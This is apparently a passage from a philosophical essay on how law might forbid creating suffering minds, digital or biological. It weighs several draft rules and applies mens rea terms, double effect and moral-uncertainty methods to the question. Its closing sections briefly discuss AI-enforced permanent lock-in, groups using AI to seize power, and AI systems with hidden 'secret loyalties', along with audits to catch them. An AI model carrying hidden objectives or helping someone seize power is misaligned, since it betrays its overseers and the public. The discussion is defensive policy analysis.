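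A temporary ban on digital minds has some expert support. The survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether a moratorium on creating them until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. Only 8 of 65 participants thought it would be bad. Someone could support such a pause without believing that suffering alone makes it wrong to create a mind.

An exemption for humans would need a definition of "human", and OpenMind could argue that Emma qualifies because it built her from scans of human brains. An exemption for living tissue would also cover brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which is as biological as a baby. Bradley and Saad mention that some researchers think such tissue may soon be a candidate for sentience. A simpler law would describe a method, forbidding anyone to create a suffering mind by running a computer program or by growing brain tissue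 outside a body. This would also leave dog breeders to the laws on painful breeding, whereas a rule that exempted only humans would ban dog breeding altogether.

The exemption shouldn't release parents from every rule, because then someone who knowingly created a human Zeke would break no law. Parents could remain under the worth-living rule while the no-suffering rule applied to machines.

The exemption also weakens the case for the no-suffering rule. Anyone who thinks parents may create Amy accepts that six months of suffering don't make it wrong to create a being with a good life. They can't object to creating a machine with the same prospects merely because it would suffer. They need some other difference between machines and children, such as that we don't know how machines' lives would go. But that is a reason to require evidence that a machine's life will be good, which the conditional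 rule does more directly.

### Pain the creator could have avoided

The worth-living rule allows pain that serves no purpose. Suppose an engineer could spare Amy her six months of suffering by changing one setting, without affecting the rest of her life. The engineer could lawfully leave the setting alone, because Amy's life would be worth living either way.

The avoidable-pain rule requires the engineer to change the setting and also forbids choosing Amy over Bobby. To apply it, a court has to know what else the creator could have made and how to compare the two lives.

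The words "at least as happy" are ambiguous. Suppose Amy could have either 60 painless happy years or 61 happy years and one year of suffering, and that happiness and suffering have equal weight. If only happiness counts, the painless life is less happy, so the creator may choose either. If suffering is subtracted from happiness, the two lives are equally happy and choosing the painful one is unlawful. Pummer thinks both choices are permissible, which favours counting happiness alone. But then a creator could make ten years of avoidable suffering lawful by adding one happy afternoon, because the painless alternative would no longer be "at least as happy". Subtracting suffering is safer because it closes this loophole, though it also forbids a few choices that seem harmless.

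The word "could" needs limits on cost and time. Clare only has to wait two months for a child who will live longer. An engineer whose field is improving could always make a less painful mind by waiting another year, so without a limit on waiting, the law would forbid every mind with pain in its life for as long as progress continued. Many couples could also reduce their child's expected suffering by using a healthier stranger's egg or sperm, but few legislators would want to require that. The avoidable-pain rule therefore needs some allowance for parents too, though a much smaller one than the no-suffering rule needs.

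Drafters might also want to require creators to give each mind the best life that it could have had. Pummer discusses a case that makes this risky. A creator has three plans, and the numbers are levels of welfare:

| Plan | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | Never exists |
| B | Never exists | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | Never exists | 100 |

Each plan gives 50 to someone who would have had 100 under another plan, so the requirement would forbid all three. If the creator could also create no one, that would be the only choice it allowed, even though every life in the table is good. One of Pummer's suggested repairs would allow the plan that fails by the least when every plan fails. These three plans fail equally, so the creator could choose any of them.

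The conditional rule allows creators to make Amy even when they could create Bobby instead. Also requiring them to reduce each mind's suffering as far as possible wouldn't change this if nothing could remove the six months of suffering from Amy's life. To prohibit creating her, legislators would have to add the avoidable-pain rule's comparison to the conditions.

### Risk, and who judges the conditions

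Oddly, the no-suffering rule forbids creating Amy, whose life will certainly be good, but allows creating the uncertain life, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing nothing but suffering. Changing "will" to "may" in the rule would forbid the uncertain life, but it would also forbid creating Bobby unless the creator could rule out any chance of pain. If courts instead waited and judged by the result, one creator in every hundred would break the law through bad luck, despite doing the same thing as the other 99.

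The conditional rule sets an explicit limit on the risk of a miserable life. A limit of one in fifty would allow someone to press the button for the uncertain life, but a limit of one in a thousand would not. The remedy condition may be stricter than either limit. If the creator must be able to provide a remedy in every outcome, the rule forbids pressing the button whatever the odds, because no remedy could help a being whose life went like Zara's.

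For artificial minds, the people judging whether the conditions are met would have to agree on which systems can suffer. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes how far apart the experts are. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms and that computation alone isn't enough. The philosopher Ned Block thinks it is still undetermined whether consciousness depends on computation, biology or both, and that we can't properly assess AI systems until we know. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI suffering is a serious near-term risk. A regulator who agreed with Seth would probably decide that a computer program can't suffer and that the rule doesn't apply to it. One who agreed with Dung might refuse permission for the same program. The law therefore has to specify what happens when regulators can't tell whether a system can suffer, and that default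 could matter more than any of the conditions.

Conditions on a mind's abilities might be easier to check than conditions on its welfare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds must be able to express their interests freely and accurately, to refuse tasks for good reasons, and to express a desire to leave their circumstances. An inspector could test whether a mind can refuse a task. Testing whether it expresses its interests accurately is harder, because the inspector needs independent evidence of what those interests are.

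The judges' own interests matter too. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind's employees raise ethical concerns about creating minds like Emma and then tend to leave quietly, which suggests that a company shouldn't judge its own case. Bradley and Saad also observe that nobody yet has an incentive to discount the interests of such minds, because useful copies of human brains are not imminent, and this is a reason to set the conditions before anyone's income depends on them.

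Applying the same procedure to parents would mean licensing them, which is dangerous because the state would then decide who may be born. A law could instead require companies to get approval in advance but let parents judge for themselves, in line with Weinberg's permissive test for reasonable risks.

### What "deliberate" means

Drafters might try to spare parents by forbidding people only to "deliberately create minds that suffer". But most couples who have a child do so deliberately, and they know that it will suffer. It matters whether the word describes the creation or the suffering. A creator might do any of the following:

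- create a mind in order that it suffer, either for the sake of the suffering or as a means to something else;
- create a mind for another reason, knowing that it will suffer;
- create a mind knowing only that it might suffer.

All three cases are deliberate on the widest reading of the word. Philosophie.ch's *Antinatalism* (2023) argues that parents who know of any risk, however small, that their child's life will be bad on balance are ethically responsible for "willfully conceiving" the child. Adding "deliberately" to a ban would exempt hardly anyone on that reading.

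Criminal law has more precise terms. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines several states of mind with respect to a result:

- A person acts *purposely* if causing the result is her conscious object.
- She acts *knowingly* if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- She acts *recklessly* if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.

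Parents who have a child like Amy cause her suffering knowingly but not purposely. The code's general definitions don't include "deliberately", and the similar words they do include would lead to different verdicts. "Intentionally" means purposely, so a ban on intentionally causing a new mind to suffer wouldn't cover these parents. A ban on wilfully causing it would, because acting knowingly is enough to act "wilfully". In the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft code, believing a result practically certain is enough to act "intentionally", so there the first ban would cover the parents too.

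Even a law that uses the word "purposely" could cover ordinary parents, depending on how it is worded. To act purposely under the *Model Penal Code*, a person must consciously aim at the conduct and its results, but need only be aware of the circumstances. If a law forbade people to "purposely create a mind capable of suffering", a court could treat the capacity for suffering as a circumstance, and every parent is aware of it. If the law specified no state of mind, the code's default would apply, and recklessness would be enough.

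Whether a risk is reckless depends partly on how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Law-abiding people have children all the time, so the standard protects ordinary parents. Makers of conscious machines have no comparable practice, so a court would have to invent one. Jurors may also struggle to identify recklessness. *The Language of Mens Rea* reports that people in earlier experiments had profound difficulty sorting some states of mind into the code's categories, particularly recklessness. A numerical limit on risk would be easier to apply.

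Someone who presses the button for the uncertain life a thousand times is practically certain to create at least one miserable life, though she doesn't know which it will be. If a company instead makes a thousand copies of a digital mind, and every copy lives the same life, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will be miserable and a 1 per cent chance that all will be. The expected number of miserable lives is ten in both cases, but only the person pressing the button could be said to know that some of her creations will be miserable. A rule that depends on knowledge would therefore be less strict for the company, which seems a mistake.

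### Foreseen pain and double effect

The principle of double effect explains why it might matter whether a creator aims at suffering or merely foresees it. According to the principle, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes four conditions from Joseph Mangan. Applied to Amy, they work as follows:

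1. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself. Starting a life seems to be.
2. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. Amy's creator wants her to have a good life.
3. The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one. Amy's happiness doesn't come from her illnesses, and even if she grieves for someone, the grief isn't what produced the love.
4. There must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect. Sixty happy years seem to be one.

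Creating a good life that includes pain usually meets these conditions, because the creators foresee the pain but don't need it for any purpose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a harm is not justified merely because the agent foresaw it without intending it, since that would allow a doctor to treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Similarly, someone who pressed Zeke's button because she liked the click would foresee his 60 years of suffering without intending them. Zara's suffering is a side effect of creating Albert, just as Amy's is a side effect of giving her a good life. If creating Amy is easier to justify, the reason must be that the happiness is her own.

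The verdict therefore depends mostly on the fourth condition, which critics of double effect consider too vague to settle it. Mangan's conditions also don't require consent, so Shiffrin's objection remains. Many accounts add that the agent must look for less harmful alternatives, and the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that she must even make some sacrifice to reduce the harm. The requirement to look for alternatives seems to favour creating Bobby over Amy, but only if the good effect is "a happy life". If it is "Amy's happy life", creating Bobby cannot achieve it, and the non-identity problem returns.

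The distinction is more useful for adding a prohibition than for granting a permission. Suppose a company creates a mind with 60 happy years and uses six months of pain to make it learn faster, as Metzinger fears some will. The worth-living rule treats this life and Amy's alike. A further clause could forbid creating a mind so that it will suffer, with an exception for pain that benefits the mind itself, as a dentist's probing benefits her patient. The clause would be valuable because a company that profits from pain has a reason to continue it, whereas someone who regrets pain as a side effect will be inclined to reduce it.

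The company might reply that it wants only the learning, and that the pain is an unfortunate side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves someone in something to further her own purpose, and whether the harm comes from that involvement, even if the harm itself isn't useful. This test rules against the company, but it might also rule against a couple who have a child because they want to be parents, since all the harms of the child's life come from involving her in their plan. Quinn would only require a greater benefit in such cases, which a good life could provide, but an absolute ban based on his test would forbid many couples from having children.

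Disapproval may also affect what judges count as intended. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A jury that disliked an AI company could call the suffering the company caused deliberate, yet excuse a parent who knew just as much.

### One miserable life among many good ones

As worded, none of the four rules lets good lives make up for a miserable one. Each applies to "a mind", so adding a billion Alberts wouldn't make it lawful to create Zara. All four therefore conflict with Pummer's view that billions of very happy lives could justify one that is barely miserable.

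Rules that allow some risk of a miserable life will, in practice, allow some miserable lives. Suppose the conditional rule set a limit of one in ten thousand for each mind, and a company created a million minds with independent risks. The company could expect a hundred miserable lives and still comply. To keep the chance of any miserable life in the project below 1 per cent, the limit for each mind would have to be about one in a hundred million. No human population could meet that standard, so a limit on whole projects would have to exempt parenthood. The same choice between limiting risk per mind and per project arises for the no-suffering and worth-living rules if "will" refers to what the creator knows about each mind separately.

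Legislators who agreed with Pummer could add an exception for misery that is an unavoidable side effect of creating enough good lives. The exception should permit such projects but not require them. Pummer supports this with a choice between two buttons. One creates a being who suffers for six months and has no happiness. The other creates a being who suffers for three years and has no happiness, along with a hundred people who each have 100 happy years. He thinks pressing the second button is permissible but not obligatory, because nothing in the miserable being's own life makes up for the suffering. All four rules would forbid both buttons, so someone who had to press one could not use the rules to choose between them.

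An exception for side effects wouldn't cover every project that produces many happy minds. OpenMind's discarded versions of Emma, for example, would be a means to the happy ones. Legislators could allow rare, unpredictable misery in a large population and still forbid a company from building miserable prototypes.

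## Choosing a rule that cannot be repealed

Legislators can repeal an ordinary law that turns out to be a mistake, but they could not repeal a permanent prohibition on creating suffering minds. The people who draft such a prohibition therefore need to consider how bad a mistake would be, as well as which rule seems best to them now.

A permanent rule against creating certain kinds of mind could be so wide that it prevents good lives for ever, or so narrow that it permits wrongs. A narrow rule is usually easier to correct, because later legislators can add prohibitions but can't remove the permanent ones. They would be unable to correct it only if the rule also guaranteed a right to create every other kind of mind, or if the people who profited from those minds could block new restrictions. Even when legislators could add a ban, it would not help beings who had already lived miserable lives.

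How bad each mistake is depends on the moral view. A ban that is too wide is an immense loss on the total view, but on a strict version of the asymmetry that loss harms no one. For Benatar, a wide ban is hardly a mistake, and each permitted life adds harm.

### Three views and three policies

Suppose a legislator is unsure which view is right. Philosophers call her degree of confidence in a view her credence in it. She has a credence of 20 per cent in the total view, 50 per cent in the strict asymmetry and 30 per cent in Benatar's view, and she must choose a permanent policy for artificial minds:

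- *Ban.* Nobody may create a mind that will suffer. Engineers can't build painless minds, so they build none.
- *Open.* The law forbids miserable lives but inspectors enforce it loosely. Of every thousand minds, 999 have lives like Amy's and one has a life like Zeke's.
- *Guarded.* Creators must remove avoidable pain and meet a strict limit on risk. They make only 900 minds, each with 60 years of happiness and one month of suffering.

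The table gives the value of each policy in years of happiness, assuming happiness and suffering have equal weight. Benatar offers no formula for the size of a harm, so his column shows only the amount of suffering.

| Policy | Total view | Strict asymmetry | Benatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | 59,380 | −60 | −560 |
| Guarded | 53,925 | 0 | −75 |

To maximise expected value, the legislator multiplies each number by her credence in the view and adds up each row. Open scores about 11,680, Guarded about 10,760 and Ban 0. She should therefore choose Open, although she is 80 per cent confident in views that rank it last. She would still choose Open if her credence in the total view were only 4 per cent and her other two credences stayed in the same proportion to each other.

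### What large populations change

Greaves and Ord (2017) argue in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that when populations are large, maximising expected value often means doing what is best on the total view, even for someone who thinks that view is probably false. Their simplest case adds one person with a good but below-average life. Suppose average welfare is 80 and hers is 20. In a group of nine, she lowers the average by 6, but in a group of 999,999 she lowers it by only 0.00006. Adding her therefore becomes less bad on the average view as the group grows, while on the total view she always adds 20. In a large enough group, adding her has the higher expected value however small one's credence in the total view.

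They get a similar result for human extinction. They suppose that humanity can expect to last a million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that people alive now could reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare. The total view then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. A credence in the total view of about 1 per cent of one's credence in the rival is therefore enough to justify the sacrifice. The stakes would be far higher with a no-suffering rule that covered parents, because extinction would be certain if people obeyed it.

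Views similar to the total view can reverse this conclusion. On a critical-level view, adding a person improves the world only if her welfare is above some positive level. Greaves and Ord show that credence in several such views works like credence in one view with an averaged level. If that level were high and the future lives were mediocre, expected value would favour preventing those lives.

Views such as the average view lose influence because the amount they put at stake stops growing. Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that asymmetric views don't have this weakness, since a larger population will contain more miserable lives. The same holds in the legislator's table, where creating a billion times as many minds would make every number a billion times larger and leave the ranking unchanged. The total view prevails there because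 Amy's life contains 120 times as much happiness as suffering, and it would prevail in a small population too.

The strict asymmetry also fits badly into this kind of calculation. If good lives add no value and any life might turn out miserable, the expected value of every new life is negative, as Rozendal notes. The strict asymmetry would then count against all parenthood, which few of its defenders intend. Thomas explains why the asymmetry is hard to reconcile with expected value theory. Pummer's view is even harder to represent, because it makes creating Amy permissible but not required, and this can't be expressed by assigning each outcome a single number. A legislator who accepts Pummer's view should therefore distrust the middle column.

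### Comparing value across theories

The calculation also assumes that a unit of value is the same size under every theory. Some philosophers deny that we can compare value across theories at all. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with a choice between four people whose average welfare is 50 and sixteen people whose average is 25. The smaller group is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger group is better by 200 on the total view. With equal credence in both views, the larger group has the higher expected value. But if we multiply all the average view's numbers by a million, its ranking of outcomes stays the same, and the smaller group now has the higher expected value. Neither theory determines which scale to use.

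Benatar's view raises the same problem for the legislator. Guarded becomes the best policy if the harms on his view count a hundred times as much as they do in the table, and Ban becomes the best if they count a thousand times as much.

Greaves and Ord describe three ways to answer the sceptics:

- Find something the theories value alike and match their scales there. The table does this with Zeke's life, which counts as −60 in every column.
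- Stretch or shrink each theory's scale so that they all have the same spread, for example by giving each theory's best option 1 and its worst option 0.
- Hold that all theories already place outcomes on one universal scale, and divide one's credence among versions of each theory that put different amounts at stake.

Giving every view the same spread changes the result completely:

| Policy | Total view | Strict asymmetry | Benatar | Expected value |
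|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Guarded | 0.91 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Open falls from first place to last, although the legislator's credences and predictions are the same. She would be unwise to make a law permanent based on a calculation that depends so heavily on an arbitrary-looking choice of scale.

Some people object to expected value because it gives unlikely theories too much influence. Greaves and Ord accept that a tiny credence that burning cats is good shouldn't guide anyone's behaviour, however high the stakes would be if it were true. But they think the total view is too plausible to dismiss like this, and suggest a credence of at least 1 per cent. Acting on it would then be more like insuring a house against an unlikely fire. This is a fair defence of taking the total view seriously, but a weaker one of letting it alone settle the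 matter permanently.

### Votes and bargaining

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. With 100 delegates, the legislator's parliament would have 20 for the total view, 50 for the strict asymmetry and 30 for Benatar's view.

A simple majority vote works badly here. Guarded beats Open by 80 votes to 20. But in a vote between Guarded and Ban, the asymmetry's delegates are indifferent and abstain, so Ban wins by 30 votes to 20. The parliament would then permanently forbid creating any life that includes pain, although only 30 delegates preferred this to Guarded.

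Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Suppose the delegates for the total view vote for Open, those for Benatar's view vote for Ban, and those for the asymmetry split evenly between Ban and Guarded. Ban then has a 55 per cent chance, Guarded 25 per cent and Open 20 per cent. On the scales from 0 to 1, this lottery has an expected score of 0.43 for the total view, 0.77 for Benatar's and 0.80 for the asymmetry. All three groups of delegates would do better if they agreed in advance to vote for Guarded, which scores 0.91, 0.87 and 1.

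Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and use a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. For each option, we raise each theory's gain over some starting point to the power of our credence in that theory, then multiply the results. We choose the option with the highest product. If each theory's starting point is its own worst outcome, Ban and Open both score 0, because each leaves at least one theory with no gain. Guarded wins with a score of 0.91^0.2 × 1^0.5 × 0.87^0.3, or about 0.94.

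This method tends to select compromises that each theory rates nearly as highly as its top option. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two theories each assign 1 to their own top option and 0 to the other's, while both assign 0.7 to a third option. The method selects the third option whenever our credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. It also needs no common unit of value.

The negotiation needs a starting point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that there is no obvious way to choose one. Every view must rank the agreement at least as high as the starting point. If the legislator's negotiation starts from a world without artificial minds, Guarded fails because it is worse on Benatar's view, and the result is Ban. If it starts from Open, any restriction fails because it is worse on the total view. A temporary ban could therefore decide the permanent rule just by being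 in force when the negotiation begins.

The result can also depend on whether we take decisions separately or together. In another of their examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give money to homeless people or to efforts to prevent extinction. She divides her credence equally between two theories. The choice about money matters much more under one theory, and the choice about killing matters much more under the other. If she bargains over both choices together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it. If she takes them separately, she should toss a coin for each, according to the method. Similarly, legislators who considered risk, needless pain and the treatment of parents one at a time could miss a good bargain.

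The Nash method can also treat a gamble between two extremes as no worse than a compromise, yet a coin toss would be a strange way to choose a permanent law. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected value.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss dividing charitable donations among causes in proportion to one's credence in the theories that support them, much as many philanthropists already do. A legislature can't divide a law in exactly this way, but it can make some parts permanent and leave others open to amendment.

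### A permanent core with an amendable remainder

Legislators can amend most of Germany's constitution, but no amendment may affect the principle of human dignity. A law on creating minds could similarly make permanent only the rules that rival moral views agree on, and leave disputed questions to ordinary statutes.

All three views seem to support two prohibitions, one on creating lives like Zeke's and one on pain that a creator could remove without losing anything good. On each view, Zeke's life is bad and such pain has no value. If a law with these prohibitions is at least as good on every view as a law without them, the legislator can justify them without a common unit of value.

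But the views all agree only on a rule against misery that the creator could avoid without giving up good lives. A permanent rule against every miserable life would forbid creating Zara even if that were the only way to create a billion people like Albert, and the total view would count the 60 billion happy years forgone as a loss. An absolute ban on using a miserable mind as a means to an end, which would cover OpenMind's prototypes, also goes further than the total view does. Someone who holds the total view might still support the ban because companies would claim far too often that their prototypes' misery was necessary.

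Needless pain raises a similar difficulty. On all the views, an engineer who can spare Amy her six months of suffering should do so. The views differ on whether the engineer should create Bobby instead of her, since a strict asymmetry applied only to whole lives gives no reason to prefer him. A rule about creating one being instead of another therefore seems better suited to the amendable part.

People can also disagree about which lives are "miserable." Clara's life, for example, is good or miserable depending on how much weight suffering gets. If the permanent text used the word without qualification, judges could settle that question for everyone who came later. The permanent text could instead forbid only the creation of lives that are miserable on any reasonable weighting, as Zeke's and Zara's are. Ordinary law could then deal with lives like Clara's, and legislators could revise it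 as they learned more.

The three theories' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Philosophers test their theories against cases like Zeke's and usually abandon those that give the wrong answer, so the surviving theories were always likely to agree about him. The better argument for making the core permanent is that a mistake would do little harm. Wrongly forbidding avoidable misery would prevent hardly any lives worth having, whereas wrongly banning all suffering could prevent all future lives.

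The main danger is that a legislature could use the amendable part to undermine the core. To help a profitable industry, it could leave the ban on misery in place and declare that computer programs are not minds. The core would therefore have to define which beings it covers, perhaps as any being that an independent body thinks has a realistic chance of suffering. A permanent definition would make a scientific judgment harder to change, so the permanent text should specify who decides and by what standard, and leave the list of qualifying systems open.

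### Review dates and delays that never end

Lobbyists can weaken any rule that legislators can review. The companies that would gain from creating minds that feel pain will have money and votes on their side, while the minds that would suffer don't exist yet and can't speak for themselves. The minds whose good lives a ban would prevent can't speak either, but their interests often coincide with the companies'. This imbalance is a reason to put the ban on avoidable misery beyond the reach of ordinary politics, but it doesn't justify doing the same for a ban on creating good lives that include pain.

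The effect of a moratorium like Metzinger's depends largely on what happens if legislators can't agree on whether to end it. If it lapses automatically, the companies can end it by blocking its renewal, but if it continues until repealed, opponents of artificial minds can keep it in place by blocking the repeal. A ban with review dates but no end date could therefore last for ever even if legislators never decided to make it permanent.

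On the total view, a delay loses little value as long as it ends. If good minds could otherwise exist for a million years, at a steady rate, a fifty-year moratorium would prevent one in 20,000 of them. A 10 per cent chance that the moratorium never ended would prevent 2,000 times as many in expectation. Yet each renewal can look like a small loss, because another ten years is a tiny part of a million. Some uncertainty about machine suffering will always remain, so the argument that justified the first extension would also justify the hundredth.

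Legislators could reduce this risk by stating at the start what they want to find out, such as whether inspectors can reliably detect pain in a particular kind of system. When the moratorium ended, they could allow the kinds of mind that passed the test and keep the ban on the rest. They could also require a larger majority for each extension. The moratorium would still be vulnerable to pressure, but if it lapsed, the permanent core would remain in force.

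According to the strict asymmetry and Benatar's view, waiting loses nothing of value, so people who hold either view may want to extend the moratorium indefinitely. Their strongest argument is that people can end a pause later but can't undo a miserable life. Someone who holds the total view can accept this and still insist on an end date, because the good lives that a pause prevents are also a permanent loss.

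### How a rule could really become permanent

No law has yet proved permanent. Constitutions are replaced after wars and revolutions, officials stop enforcing rules they dislike, and juries refuse to convict. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) could remove these ways of escaping a law. The report argues that institutions run by such AI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years.

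Such machinery could enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *Here Are The Pathways* describes how a group might use AI to seize power and establish a totalitarian regime, for example through better surveillance or systems with secret loyalties (hidden objectives that favour someone). Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed audits to catch such systems. An AI that enforced a permanent law on creating minds would need similar audits, because anyone who secretly controlled it could decide which beings counted as minds.

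A country or company with a large enough lead might also make its choices permanent without passing any law. Researchers at Forethought have discussed whether the United States could use its dominance in space launches to shut rivals out of space. If it did, its policy on artificial minds might govern most of the minds that ever exist, even if other countries had set dates to review their own policies.

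*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for adapting existing liberal institutions to manage the far future rather than creating radical new ones. It criticises two proposals, the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible, and "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could go on to a very good future. It argues that both sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. A worldwide moratorium on creating minds carries some of the same risk, because someone would have to monitor everyone's computers.

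A short constitutional core with ordinary statutes around it would need less new power than an AI guardian. It would also be less secure, since a revolution could abolish it. This weakness would let later generations remove the core if it turned out to be wrong, though people who are certain that the core is right will see it as a defect.
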